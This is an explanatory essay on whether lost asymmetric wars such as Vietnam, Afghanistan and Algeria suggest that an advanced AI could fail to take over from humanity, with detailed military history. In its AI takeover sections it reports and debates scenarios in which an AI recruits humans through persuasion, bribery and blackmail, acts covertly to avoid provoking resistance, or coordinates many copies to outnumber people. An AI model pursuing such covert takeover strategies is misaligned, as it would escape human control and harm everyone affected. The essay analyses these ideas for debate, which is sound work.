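# Wars lost by the stronger side, and what they show about a contest between AI and humanity

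## What is the argument from lost asymmetric wars?

The argument from lost asymmetric wars holds that a large lead in technology and intelligence would not guarantee that an advanced AI would win a conflict with humanity. Powerful states with better weapons, better organisation and larger planning staffs have lost wars to much weaker opponents, as France did in Algeria and the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Some people who doubt that an AI could seize control of the world make this argument, citing these wars or cases like them. Military analysts make a related point about human armies that expect AI to win their wars for them.

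Vietnam is the usual example. On 25 April 1975, five days before Saigon fell, two colonels on a joint military team, one American and one North Vietnamese, were talking in Hanoi. The American said, "You know you never defeated us on the battlefield." The North Vietnamese colonel replied, "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant."

The American was Harry Summers, who wrote *On Strategy*, a study of the Vietnam War, for the US Army War College in 1981. *On Strategy* describes an army that succeeded, in logistics and tactics, at everything it set out to do. At the height of the war, the army moved almost a million soldiers a year in and out of Vietnam, fed and armed them, and drove the enemy back in battle after battle, but North Vietnam still won the war.

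Summers also recorded a joke from the closing days of the war. When the Nixon administration took office in 1969, officials fed a Pentagon computer all the data on the two countries (population, national product, tanks, ships, aircraft) and asked it when the United States would win. The computer answered, "You won in 1964!" The story is apocryphal, and its dates vary, but Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017) found some factual basis for it. In October 1967 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American strategists wanted a single "victory index" combining enemy infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads, and that top intelligence officials had tried and failed to work one out. A separate programme, the Hamlet Evaluation System, surveyed 12,000 villages and produced about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month.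 Because officials wanted to see progress, the people collecting the data had a reason to report it.

Summers thought the computer lacked any measure of national will. This was a fault in its inputs as much as in its reasoning, and a far more capable machine might not repeat it. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether it would.

### Terms

An asymmetric conflict is a war between sides whose material power (troops, population, industry) differs greatly. The political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft (2001) set the threshold at ten to one, measuring power by population and armed forces, an admittedly imperfect measure. Strength is relative to an opponent, so Italy in 1935 was weak compared with Nazi Germany but strong compared with Ethiopia. The side with more material power is called the strong actor and the other the weak actor, whoever wins.

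In Vietnam, Algeria and Afghanistan, the stronger side faced an insurgency, which is an organised armed struggle against a government or occupier, usually from within the population. Insurgents mostly rely on guerrilla warfare, in which small groups strike, disperse and avoid pitched battle. Counterinsurgency is the military, police and political effort to defeat them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, though definitions vary widely. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against people's will. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let an AI, a company or a state dominate all its rivals.

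No superintelligence exists in late 2026, but AI systems already work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are also used in war. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* (Feffer, 2026) describes how the US military used Anthropic's model Claude to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

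### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Sides with better technology, organisation and planning have lost wars to weaker opponents.
2. An AI's advantage over humanity would be an advantage of that kind.
3. Therefore such an advantage may not be enough for an AI to win.

Nobody disputes that such defeats have happened, but the word "planning" in the first premise is open to question. Summers thought that the United States planned its logistics superbly and its strategy badly. In his view, civilian analysts had worked out why to fight and with what means, but the military never worked out how to use those means to reach the end. *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam* (Clemis, 2025) likewise blames the defeat on a preference for battlefield strength over the other elements of national power. If these accounts are right, the better-equipped side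 lost in Vietnam through poor strategy, and a superintelligence would, by definition, be very good at strategy. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the American planners were highly intelligent by any ordinary standard and still made the mistake.

The conclusion has a modest form and a strong form. The modest form is that an AI would not be certain to win. One sound example is enough to support this, provided the second premise holds. It counts against anyone who treats technical superiority as a guarantee of victory, and some writers come close to doing so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AGI to provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" (quoted in Lindsay 2025, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). But the modest conclusion rules out very little. Someone who thinks an AI takeover attempt would have a 60 or 95 per cent chance of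 success can accept it without changing their estimate.

The strong form of the argument is that an AI would be unlikely to win. Examples alone cannot establish this; we also need to know how often the stronger side loses wars between very unequal sides. Vietnam and Afghanistan are famous partly because the result surprised people. Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, calls it "puzzling" that the strong sometimes lose, which would be an odd word to use if they usually lost. The rate is not enough either, because strong actors lose for particular reasons, which may not apply to an AI. If one reason is that the public at home tires of a distant war, it matters whether an AI would have anything like a public at home. The strong form could also be right even if strong actors usually win, because an AI's war against humanity might resemble the wars they lose.

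The argument should also account for the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Small expeditions brought down both, and people who worry about AI takeover cite these conquests as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

### Armies that use AI

Writers who draw on these wars are often thinking of human armies, which makes the second premise easy for them to defend. A state that equips its forces with AI has better tools, but it is still the same sort of actor that failed in Afghanistan, with the same voters and allies and much the same aims.

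The political scientist Alex Weisiger states the argument most plainly in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The United States could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq, and a lack of military capacity was not the reason, so even far more capacity would not have solved the problem. Weisiger thinks AGI might make the political problem worse, because people may resist an occupier harder if they suspect that every conciliatory message is machine-made propaganda.

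Weisiger's second argument does not depend on insurgency. In a competitive setting, opponents learn to be unpredictable. They can choose among moves at random, with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each will, on average, lose only a third of the rounds to the cleverest opponent. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time. The point is sound but applies less widely than it seems to, because rock-paper-scissors is an evenly matched game and wars often are not. Randomising hides which option a player will take, but it does not make bad options better. Weisiger accepts that some AGI weapons would change war dramatically, and claims only that their advantages are easy to overstate.

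Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity and international relations at Georgia Tech, published an essay on the same day as Weisiger's in November 2025. Lindsay names no lost war, but argues that machines can gather data and strike targets while judgement about goals and values remains with humans, and that wars are contests between people "resolved to kill and die". Lindsay lists "stumbling into long bloody wars that AI fails to win" among the dangers. This is a reasonable warning to overconfident governments, and the history supports it. The argument is weaker against the idea of AI takeover, because Lindsay puts the chance of AGI at close to zero and assumes that people will go on setting the goals. People who fear a takeover dispute both points, and the record of past wars cannot settle them.

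Feffer's essay of April 2026 draws more explicitly on history. Feffer argues against the hope that AI-assisted air power would bring a quick victory over Iran, pointing out that the Vietnamese endured massive bombing, that Iraqi insurgents destroyed American forces with improvised explosives, and that the Taliban outwaited an occupying army. Feffer also gives a counterexample, Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in 2020, when drones bought with oil money destroyed older Soviet air defences. Feffer's conclusion is modest: "Sometimes the gadgets win". Satterfield and Grimm, two US Air Force majors, likewise wrote in *The Hill* in 2023 that AI is an important tool but "not a guarantee of victory".

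### AI takeover

Applying the argument to AI takeover requires defending the second premise, and few writers do so at length. One of the fuller attempts is Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, summer 2023). It argues against a familiar kind of scenario in which an AI without a body recruits human accomplices by persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and stays several steps ahead of every government.

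Elkus's historical case is Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which he made largely alone and in secret. To learn which Ukrainians would collaborate and which would fight, Putin relied on informants, spies and senior officers, none of whom could safely contradict him. People at each level told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus connects this to what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many ways faulty information, breakdowns and other people spoil a plan. Elkus complains that in stories of AI doom, only the humans meet friction. Yet people constantly game the machines that manage them, as when Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger surge prices. And American health authorities, despite enormous resources, could not get the public to wear masks.

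Elkus's essay is a good corrective to a certain style of takeover story, but how far its argument applies depends on how much the AI needs people. Friction like Putin's arises inside the strong actor's own organisation, so an AI that could work through copies of itself or through machines would suffer less of it. The mask example also involves a harder task than the conspirator's, since a health campaign has to persuade most of the population and a plot needs only some recruits. Elkus admits that none of the objections "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios, but ends by suggesting that perhaps the machines cannot win either.

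The war in Afghanistan came up in a forum discussion of decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that one party could pull decisively ahead even if AI improved gradually. One analogy imagined the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910. A commenter objected that this Germany would run out of fuel and munitions, and offered the American invasion of Afghanistan as a close real match for the thirty-year gap, since most of the serious weapons there were left over from the war with the Soviet Union that ended in 1989. The United States still suffered a political defeat. The person defending the analogy accepted the example but did not know what lesson to draw from it for AGI. The commenter had no clear lesson either, beyond extreme caution about modelling assumptions and a suspicion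 that capability cannot be separated from the goal it is meant to serve.

Others make the argument more briefly. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski cites the emus that defeated Australian machine-gunners. A reader's comment in the online magazine The Argument compares faith in superior intelligence to the US Air Force general Curtis LeMay's faith in bombing. The commenter says bombing has won only one war, and that an invasion was also threatened in that case. The comparison is suggestive, but LeMay was committed to one method, and people who fear a superintelligence expect it to find others.

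The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defends the strong conclusion, though he argues from games rather than wars. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel points out that an ordinary chess player can beat a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, a thirty-second head start would probably let a great human player win consistently. Hoel compares a lone superintelligence facing humanity to a player with a single drone on a map already covered by the enemy's bases.

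Here the AI is the weak actor. It may be cleverer than anyone alive, but humanity has the numbers, the territory and the armies, and by Arreguin-Toft's measure that makes humanity the strong side by far more than ten to one. If that is right, Vietnam and Afghanistan are awkward evidence for a sceptic, because the side in the AI's position won both wars. Those wars support humanity's chances only if the AI has already become materially powerful, or if an advantage in intelligence fails in the same way as an advantage in troops and firepower. The second may be true, but research on asymmetric conflict that measures strength by population and armed forces does not test it.

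Some people do take the first scenario seriously. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and command more resources, and could then win if they coordinated, even without superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, takes a view closer to Elkus's, that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce before any single AI outthinks the world. One reader answered that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share its memories.

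The Viet Cong and the Taliban knew whom they were fighting, but a conflict with an AGI might not resemble a war at all. The forum post *More thoughts on the human AGI war* endorses an earlier essay's prediction that an AGI would make slow, secret moves, none alarming enough to provoke a collective response, and that people would probably never unite against it.

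## How did the stronger side lose in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Algeria?

The three wars ended differently. A regular army with tanks took Saigon two years after the last American combat troops had gone home. The government the United States had built in Kabul fell to insurgents while American troops were still leaving. In Algeria, the French army had largely beaten the insurgents in the field before France gave up the country. But in each war, the stronger side wanted to keep in power a kind of government that many people there opposed, and the fighting it was good at did not achieve that.

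### Vietnam

After France's departure, the Geneva Accords of 1954 divided Vietnam in two. Ho Chi Minh's communists governed the north with Soviet backing, and Ngo Dinh Diem governed the south with American backing. The Viet Cong then led a communist insurgency in the south. The United States deployed about 200,000 troops in 1965 and had more than half a million there in 1969. It wanted a stable non-communist state that could eventually survive without American troops. To achieve this, American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point", where the Viet Cong would lose more people to death and defection than it could recruit.

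The United States had far more firepower than its enemies. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) puts the tonnage of explosives dropped at more than twice that of the Second World War. South Vietnam, the country the Americans were defending, was hit with four times as much as the North, or about 500 pounds per inhabitant. About 58,000 Americans died in the war. The Vietnamese government estimated in 1995 that more than 3 million Vietnamese had died between 1954 and 1975, over 2 million of them civilians, and a 2008 study in the *British Medical Journal* put the toll at 3.8 million. All sides killed large numbers of people, and estimates of each side's share vary widely.

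The Viet Cong could not match this firepower and mostly did not try. Many of its fighters were part-time guerrillas who stayed close to their own villages, where outsiders could not tell them from their neighbours. It also had sympathisers in almost every branch of the South Vietnamese army. Soviet observers watched for American bombers heading towards its headquarters and passed on warnings. North Vietnam sent soldiers and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos and Cambodia.

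### The sensor barrier

The United States also had far better means of collecting and processing information, which makes Vietnam more relevant to AI than an advantage in bombs and troops alone would. The most ambitious American attempt to use this advantage was an electronic barrier across the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. He turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon. They told him that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war, and proposed using mines and battery-powered sensors against supply traffic in Laos instead. McNamara went ahead over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Laos was officially neutral, and according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, Washington did not allow large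 numbers of ground troops in to stop the trucks.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the Trail. Some were microphones that hung in trees by camouflaged parachutes, and others were spikes that detected ground vibrations. An Air Force officer boasted in 1971, "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine." Planes circling overhead day and night relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful IBM computers then available matched each signal to a map of the Trail. Analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction, and strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes.

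The North Vietnamese found ways to defeat the sensors. They destroyed some, drove animals up the Trail to set off false alarms, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the devices that detected human sweat. Frogs, thunder and rain also caused false alarms. According to the Air Force's own history, *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the larger difficulty was that sensors could monitor only roads the Americans already knew about. The Trail may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, and every dry season the Americans discovered stretches they had never suspected.

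Nobody could establish how much damage the bombing did. The Seventh Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over four dry seasons. Senate staff noted that the latest year's figure was larger than the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam, and the intelligence agencies began discounting pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the critics may have been too skeptical, citing an Air Force historian who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported.

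Even if the claims were right, the effect on the war was small. Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst cited by Nalty, estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imported cargo started down the Trail, and that more than two thirds of this got through. The guerrillas needed few supplies. North Vietnam could also choose when to fight, so it could build up supplies before attacking. The barrier cost the United States over $2 billion to set up and about $200 million a year to run, while the Soviet Union, China and their allies replaced the trucks and equipment North Vietnam lost.

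In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, much of it brought down the Ho Chi Minh Trail without the Americans noticing. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at the Air Force's Pacific headquarters, concluded that the sensors had worked, but that the Americans had mistakenly assumed they covered the whole road network, when they covered only the part the Americans knew about. Covering the rest would have taken many more sensors, and ground patrols to find the roads. The expense and loss of life would have been prohibitive. A cleverer analyst might have guessed sooner that roads were missing from the map, but would still have needed some way to find them.

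The sensors did better at Khe Sanh in 1968. They tracked the North Vietnamese troops around the Marine base so well that even the Marines, who disliked the barrier scheme, praised the sensors. Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, later argued that the last two dry-season campaigns had cut supplies sharply, and that dwindling stocks might have pushed North Vietnam into invading when it did. Nalty accepts that this is possible but doubts that the campaign did more than inconvenience the enemy.

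### The hamlet scores

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which produced those tens of thousands of pages a month, was supposed to monitor the villages as the sensors monitored the Trail. McNamara asked the CIA for it in October 1966 because he wanted a reliable measure of progress in a war without front lines. Oliver Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* describes the American district advisers who filled in the monthly reports as "embodied sensors". Few of them spoke much Vietnamese, so they relied on local officials and interpreters to tell them what villagers thought.

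At first the advisers graded each hamlet from A to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the Pentagon hired a consulting firm to build a more objective system. In the revised system, advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade. Air planners used the grade as one factor in deciding where to bomb. Decades later, Dell and Querubin used this system to study whether the bombing had worked.

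A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would not show what the bombing did. The Air Force bombed places where the insurgency was strong, so bombed hamlets would have had more insurgents even if the bombs had done nothing. To measure the effect, a researcher needs pairs of hamlets that were alike in every other way, where something close to chance decided which one the Air Force bombed, and the computer's rounding provided such pairs.

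The algorithm sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group it started by treating the five grades as equally likely and then used Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out how probable each grade was given the answers. It then took an average, counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1:

score = 5·P(A) + 4·P(B) + 3·P(C) + 2·P(D) + 1·P(E)

Next the computer rounded the result to the nearest whole number. A hamlet with 4.4999 became a B and one with 4.5001 became an A, although there was no real difference between them. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores into one overall grade, the only one planners saw for each hamlet. Nobody at the time saw the unrounded numbers, because the computer never printed or saved them. Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from data tapes and from the algorithm's probability tables, which they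 found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington.

They then compared hamlets that had landed just below a threshold with hamlets just above one. In the following quarter, those just below had air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas in 5.4 percentage points more months, against an average of 28 per cent. This extra bombing came from rounding alone, so its effects show what bombing did:

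effect of bombing = (difference in outcomes) ÷ (difference in bombing)

This comparison works only if the two sets of hamlets were otherwise alike and the grade affected them only through bombing. There is good evidence for both assumptions. The hamlets looked similar before the computer graded them, and the grade did not affect where American or South Vietnamese ground troops went in the next quarter. In a 1969 trial run, when the computer calculated grades but planners did not receive them, hamlets just below a threshold got no extra bombing.

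The bombing made the insurgency stronger. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average level. On average, there were strikes in about a quarter of the months until the Americans withdrew.

| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 points |
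| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads matter most here because their members came from the village, so an increase in squads means new local recruits and not just fighters moving in from somewhere else. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that bombing one village frightened its neighbours into abandoning the Viet Cong. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made the Air Force more likely to bomb it again.

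The estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the guerrilla-squad figure runs from about 5 to 49 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a grade, without detailed intelligence about what was there, and strikes on known targets may have worked better. The data begin in 1969, well into the war. But the public opinion surveys and the armed forces' own records support the same conclusion.

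A second comparison supports the first. The Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army the one below it. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large search-and-destroy raids, while the Marines put small units into villages to work with local forces, and built schools and clinics. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary had fewer armed Viet Cong and fewer attacks, though the Viet Cong's political organisation was about as active there. People in the Marines' region were also 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. Dell and Querubin accept that the two services may have differed in other ways, and they do not claim that the Marines' approach was better than staying out of Vietnam.

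This study offers evidence both for and against the argument from lost wars. The sceptic can point out that the most computerised military in the world built a machine for choosing targets, and that the resulting bombing won recruits for the enemy. But the evidence that bombing was backfiring was already on the Pentagon's own tapes. Simple correlations, without the rounding trick, give similar results, although an analyst in 1971 could not have known whether to trust them. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, called Vietnam "the most extensively commented on but least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory". He suspected that full use of the hamlet data would have to wait for academics, but a much better analyst might have managed it at the time.

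Policymakers might not have listened to evidence that bombing did not work. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's National Security Adviser, recommended bombing partly because he thought it would be worth it "even if it fails", since nobody could then accuse the administration of not having done all it could. Evidence of failure was not going to change his mind.

### How the war in Vietnam ended

American bombing helped the South Vietnamese army stop North Vietnam's invasion in 1972. In heavy, sustained battles, the North could no longer control how fast it used up men and supplies. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973 and withdrew. North Vietnam kept troops in the South and went on sending them equipment, while Congress cut American aid to Saigon. In the spring of 1975 the North attacked again, and this time the South had no American air support. North Vietnamese tanks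 entered Saigon on 30 April.

The guerrillas did not take the capital. They had suffered terrible losses in the Tet Offensive of 1968, and by the end a regular army with Soviet and Chinese weapons did most of the fighting. Fear of war with the Soviet Union and China also restrained the Americans, who never used nuclear weapons. The winning side had one superpower's help, and the other superpower had withdrawn its troops, so the war was not simply a victory of peasants over technology. The insurgency still mattered a great deal because it prolonged the war and raised American casualties and spending. Without it, the war might have ended differently.

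### Afghanistan

The United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001 because the Taliban, who governed most of the country, were sheltering al-Qaeda after the attacks of 11 September. It needed very few troops of its own, because a few hundred CIA officers and special forces soldiers directed air strikes in support of Afghan militias already fighting the Taliban. Kabul fell in November, and the Taliban's base in Kandahar fell in December. People who think a large technical lead wins wars quickly can cite those two months as evidence.

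The Taliban's leaders escaped into Pakistan, where they had sanctuary, meaning a place where insurgents can rest and rearm without being attacked. Pakistan was officially an American ally, but parts of its security services helped the Taliban. The United States sent drones over the border region but would not invade Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and was a supply route for the American army. The Taliban rebuilt, and from the mid-2000s they fought with roadside bombs, ambushes and assassinations, and set up their own courts and governors in the countryside. American troop numbers in Afghanistan peaked at about 100,000 in 2010 and 2011, alongside tens of thousands of troops from allied countries.

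CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"* describes how a war to eliminate al-Qaeda grew to also target the Taliban, and then corrupt officials in the Afghan government. The first draft of the 2009 strategy did not mention al-Qaeda, because the administration no longer thought it was a problem.

Much of what we know about the reconstruction of Afghanistan comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an independent agency that Congress created to oversee it. SIGAR's report *What We Need to Learn* (2021) drew on thousands of documents and more than 760 interviews. The United States had spent $145 billion on reconstruction, apart from the much larger cost of the fighting. SIGAR found that the US government had struggled to form a coherent strategy and to judge how long the work would take. Its projects often could not last without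 American support. It lacked trained staff, underestimated how much insecurity would get in the way, misread Afghan society, and seldom knew what effect its programmes were having. There were gains, such as lower child mortality. But the inspector general, John Sopko, wrote that "the overall picture is bleak" if the goal was a country that could sustain itself and pose little threat (quoted in The Fiscal Times).

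An official who helped to design the Afghan army told SIGAR that American troops had expected to leave by 2004. More than 2,300 American service members had died by the time Sopko (2020) testified to Congress. He said that most soldiers and officials stayed in Afghanistan for a year or less. Their replacements arrived knowing little about what their predecessors had tried or whether it had worked.

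Better management might have avoided many of these failures. An AI that kept its memories, for example, would not have to relearn the country every year. Perliger (2021), in *Why did a military superpower fail in Afghanistan?*, argues instead that no army could have succeeded, however large or skilled. A leader who needs foreign soldiers to stay in power will find it hard to win legitimacy at home, and military superiority did nothing to weaken the Taliban's message that the government was corrupt and had betrayed Islam.

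Perliger's short essay offers examples (Lebanon, Somalia, Iraq) more than a test of its claim. West Germany and Japan are obvious counterexamples, since both became stable democracies after American occupation, but both had surrendered first and had strong states to rebuild. SIGAR's record cannot settle the question either, because the American effort in Afghanistan was badly run and extremely ambitious.

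In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, in talks that left out the Afghan government. President Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. The Afghan army and police officially had about 300,000 members, several times as many as the Taliban, though many of those listed had deserted, died or never existed. They also depended on American air support and on foreign contractors to keep their own aircraft flying, and they were losing both. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. Many units surrendered or made deals without much of a fight, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. Afghan soldiers and police had been willing to fight earlier in the war, and at least 66,000 had died in the previous twenty years, but by August 2021 few saw much point in dying for that government.

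The Soviet Union had already fought a similar war in Afghanistan. It invaded in December 1979 to rescue a communist government from a rebellion, and kept around 100,000 troops there for most of the next decade. Soviet forces held the cities and main roads but could not hold the countryside. The rebels, known as the mujahideen, had sanctuary in Pakistan. Saudi Arabia gave them money, and the United States gave them weapons, including shoulder-fired missiles that threatened Soviet helicopters from 1986. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died, along with perhaps a million Afghans. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989.

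The government the Soviets left behind lasted three years, far longer than most observers expected or than the American-backed one did. It fell in April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved and the money, fuel and weapons stopped. Its survival apparently depended less on foreign troops than on foreign supplies, which is some evidence that Moscow built a sturdier client than Washington did, or at least one better able to manage without foreign troops.

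### Algeria

Algeria is the clearest case of the stronger side winning most of the fighting and still losing the war. France had ruled the country since the 1830s and treated northern Algeria as part of France. About a million European settlers lived there among some nine million Muslims, most of whom had few political rights. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt for independence on 1 November 1954 with perhaps a thousand poorly armed fighters, and France fought to keep Algeria French.

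France sent conscripts as well as professional soldiers, and by the late 1950s it had more than 400,000 troops in Algeria, plus tens of thousands of Algerian auxiliaries known as *harkis*. The FLN probably never had more than a few tens of thousands of fighters inside the country. They ambushed patrols, killed officials and Muslims who cooperated with France, and planted bombs in cafés used by Europeans. In 1957 French paratroopers broke the FLN's network in Algiers within months through mass arrests and systematic torture. These methods helped them identify the network's members, but also turned part of the French public against the war.

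The FLN had sanctuaries too, in newly independent Tunisia and Morocco, and France dealt with this problem far better than the Americans later did. In 1957 its army finished the Morice Line along the Tunisian frontier, an electrified fence about 200 miles long with minefields, radar and floodlights. Some 80,000 soldiers guarded it. When an alarm showed where someone had cut the wire, artillery shelled the spot and mobile units hunted down whoever had got through. The FLN lost thousands of fighters in attempted crossings in the first half of 1958 and then largely stopped trying. Its best-equipped troops spent the rest of the war in Tunisia, unable to reach the fighting.

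According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, objected to McNamara's barrier because he thought people would get through any fence unless soldiers stood ready to shoot them. The French fence had those soldiers, and it ran through country far more open than the jungles of Laos. Technology did help the stronger side in Algeria, when the army had enough soldiers to support it.

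In 1959 General Maurice Challe used this advantage to sweep the country region by region, with helicopters carrying elite troops to wherever the rebels appeared. By 1960 the FLN's larger units inside Algeria had broken up into small bands, short of weapons and mostly trying to survive. That June one of its regional commanders, Si Salah, went secretly to Paris with two colleagues and met President Charles de Gaulle to discuss a ceasefire. The talks failed, but the trip suggests that these commanders did not expect to win.

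By then the war had done more damage to politics in Paris than to the French army. In May 1958 settlers who feared that a new government would negotiate with the FLN stormed the government building in Algiers, and senior officers sided with them. Paratroopers from Algeria seized Corsica, and the army prepared to land in Paris. Parliament gave in and brought back de Gaulle, who had led the Free French in the Second World War, and the Fourth Republic ended. The officers expected him to keep Algeria French, but in September 1959 he offered Algerians a choice about their future, and in January 1961 about three quarters of French voters approved.

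In April 1961 four generals, including Challe, seized power in Algiers to stop de Gaulle. He appealed to the troops over the radio, most conscripts refused to follow the plotters, and the coup collapsed within days. France and the FLN signed a ceasefire at Évian in March 1962, and Algeria became independent that July.

Military success had not changed what most Algerians wanted. When de Gaulle visited in December 1960, huge crowds of Muslims carried FLN flags through Algiers, where French paratroopers had crushed the FLN's network three years before. The army had also moved some two million villagers into guarded settlements to cut them off from the rebels, which won it little support. Abroad, the FLN sent diplomats to the United Nations and formed a government in exile that a growing number of states recognised. France could probably have held the country for years, but only by keeping a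 large army there indefinitely, and de Gaulle decided that this was not worth it. Such decisions are the subject of research on resolve, meaning how much a side will endure before it gives up its aim.

### What the losers lost

About 25,000 French soldiers died in Algeria. Estimates of Algerian deaths run from a few hundred thousand, the range most historians favour, to the Algerian government's figure of 1.5 million. The United States lost 58,000 people in Vietnam and about 2,400 in Afghanistan, a tiny fraction of its population in either case. The defeated countries lost money and prestige, and France also had to replace its constitution. But the French economy boomed through the 1960s, and sixteen years after the fall of Saigon the United States was the world's only superpower. The Soviet Union did break up less than three years after leaving Afghanistan, but no Afghan army had invaded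 it, and historians mostly put more weight on its failing economy and on nationalism in its republics than on the war.

The people who could not leave fared much worse. The South Vietnamese state disappeared, and the new rulers sent hundreds of thousands of its soldiers and officials to prison camps. Crowds at Kabul airport tried to board the last American planes. France disarmed many of the *harkis*, the Algerians who had fought on its side, and left them behind. By most estimates, other Algerians killed tens of thousands of them. Most of Algeria's European settlers fled to France in 1962, though many had never lived there.

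Unlike these people, the governments in Washington, Moscow and Paris could bring their soldiers home. The Viet Cong, the Taliban, the mujahideen and the FLN lacked the means to follow them there and had little wish to.

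## How often does the stronger side lose?

Much stronger sides lost wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Algeria. To find out how often this happens, political scientists have tried to list every war between very unequal sides and count the results. In the best-known count, the stronger side won about seven in ten of these wars over two centuries, but only about half of those in the late twentieth century.

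### Counting unequal wars

That count comes from Arreguin-Toft, who published it in an article in 2001 and updated it in a book in 2005. Arreguin-Toft took most of the cases from the Correlates of War, an academic database, and kept to conflicts with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. The measure of each side's power was a simple product:

power = population × armed forces

Great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, so Arreguin-Toft halved the stronger side's score. He listed a war if the halved score was still at least five times the weaker side's, which is the ten-to-one threshold before halving. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, against North Vietnam's 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Even after halving, the American score was about fifty times the North Vietnamese one.

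Ten to one is a smaller gap than it sounds because the formula multiplies two numbers. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers has a ten-to-one advantage, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. Many people would consider such a war uneven but not hopeless for the weaker side.

Arreguin-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong actor. The percentages below come from his book, and the numbers of wins are calculated from them.

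| Period | Wars | Strong actor won | Strong actor did not win | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 62 | 16 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 28 | 15 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 21 | 22 | 48.8% |
| All | 198 | 141 | 57 | 71.2% |

Each row covers so few wars that chance could explain some of the differences. If we treat the wars as a random sample, the margin of error on each of the last two rows is about 15 percentage points either way. The drop from 65 to 49 per cent could be chance, but the drop from 88 to 49 almost certainly is not. Arreguin-Toft found the same overall trend when he divided the wars into ten-year or five-year periods.

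The growing use of guerrilla warfare by weak sides against conventional armies explains only part of the fall in the strong side's win rate. Arreguin-Toft classed each war by whether the two sides used the same general approach, as when one regular army fights another. When they did, the strong side's share of wins still fell from 93 per cent in 1800–1849 to 68 per cent in 1950–2003.

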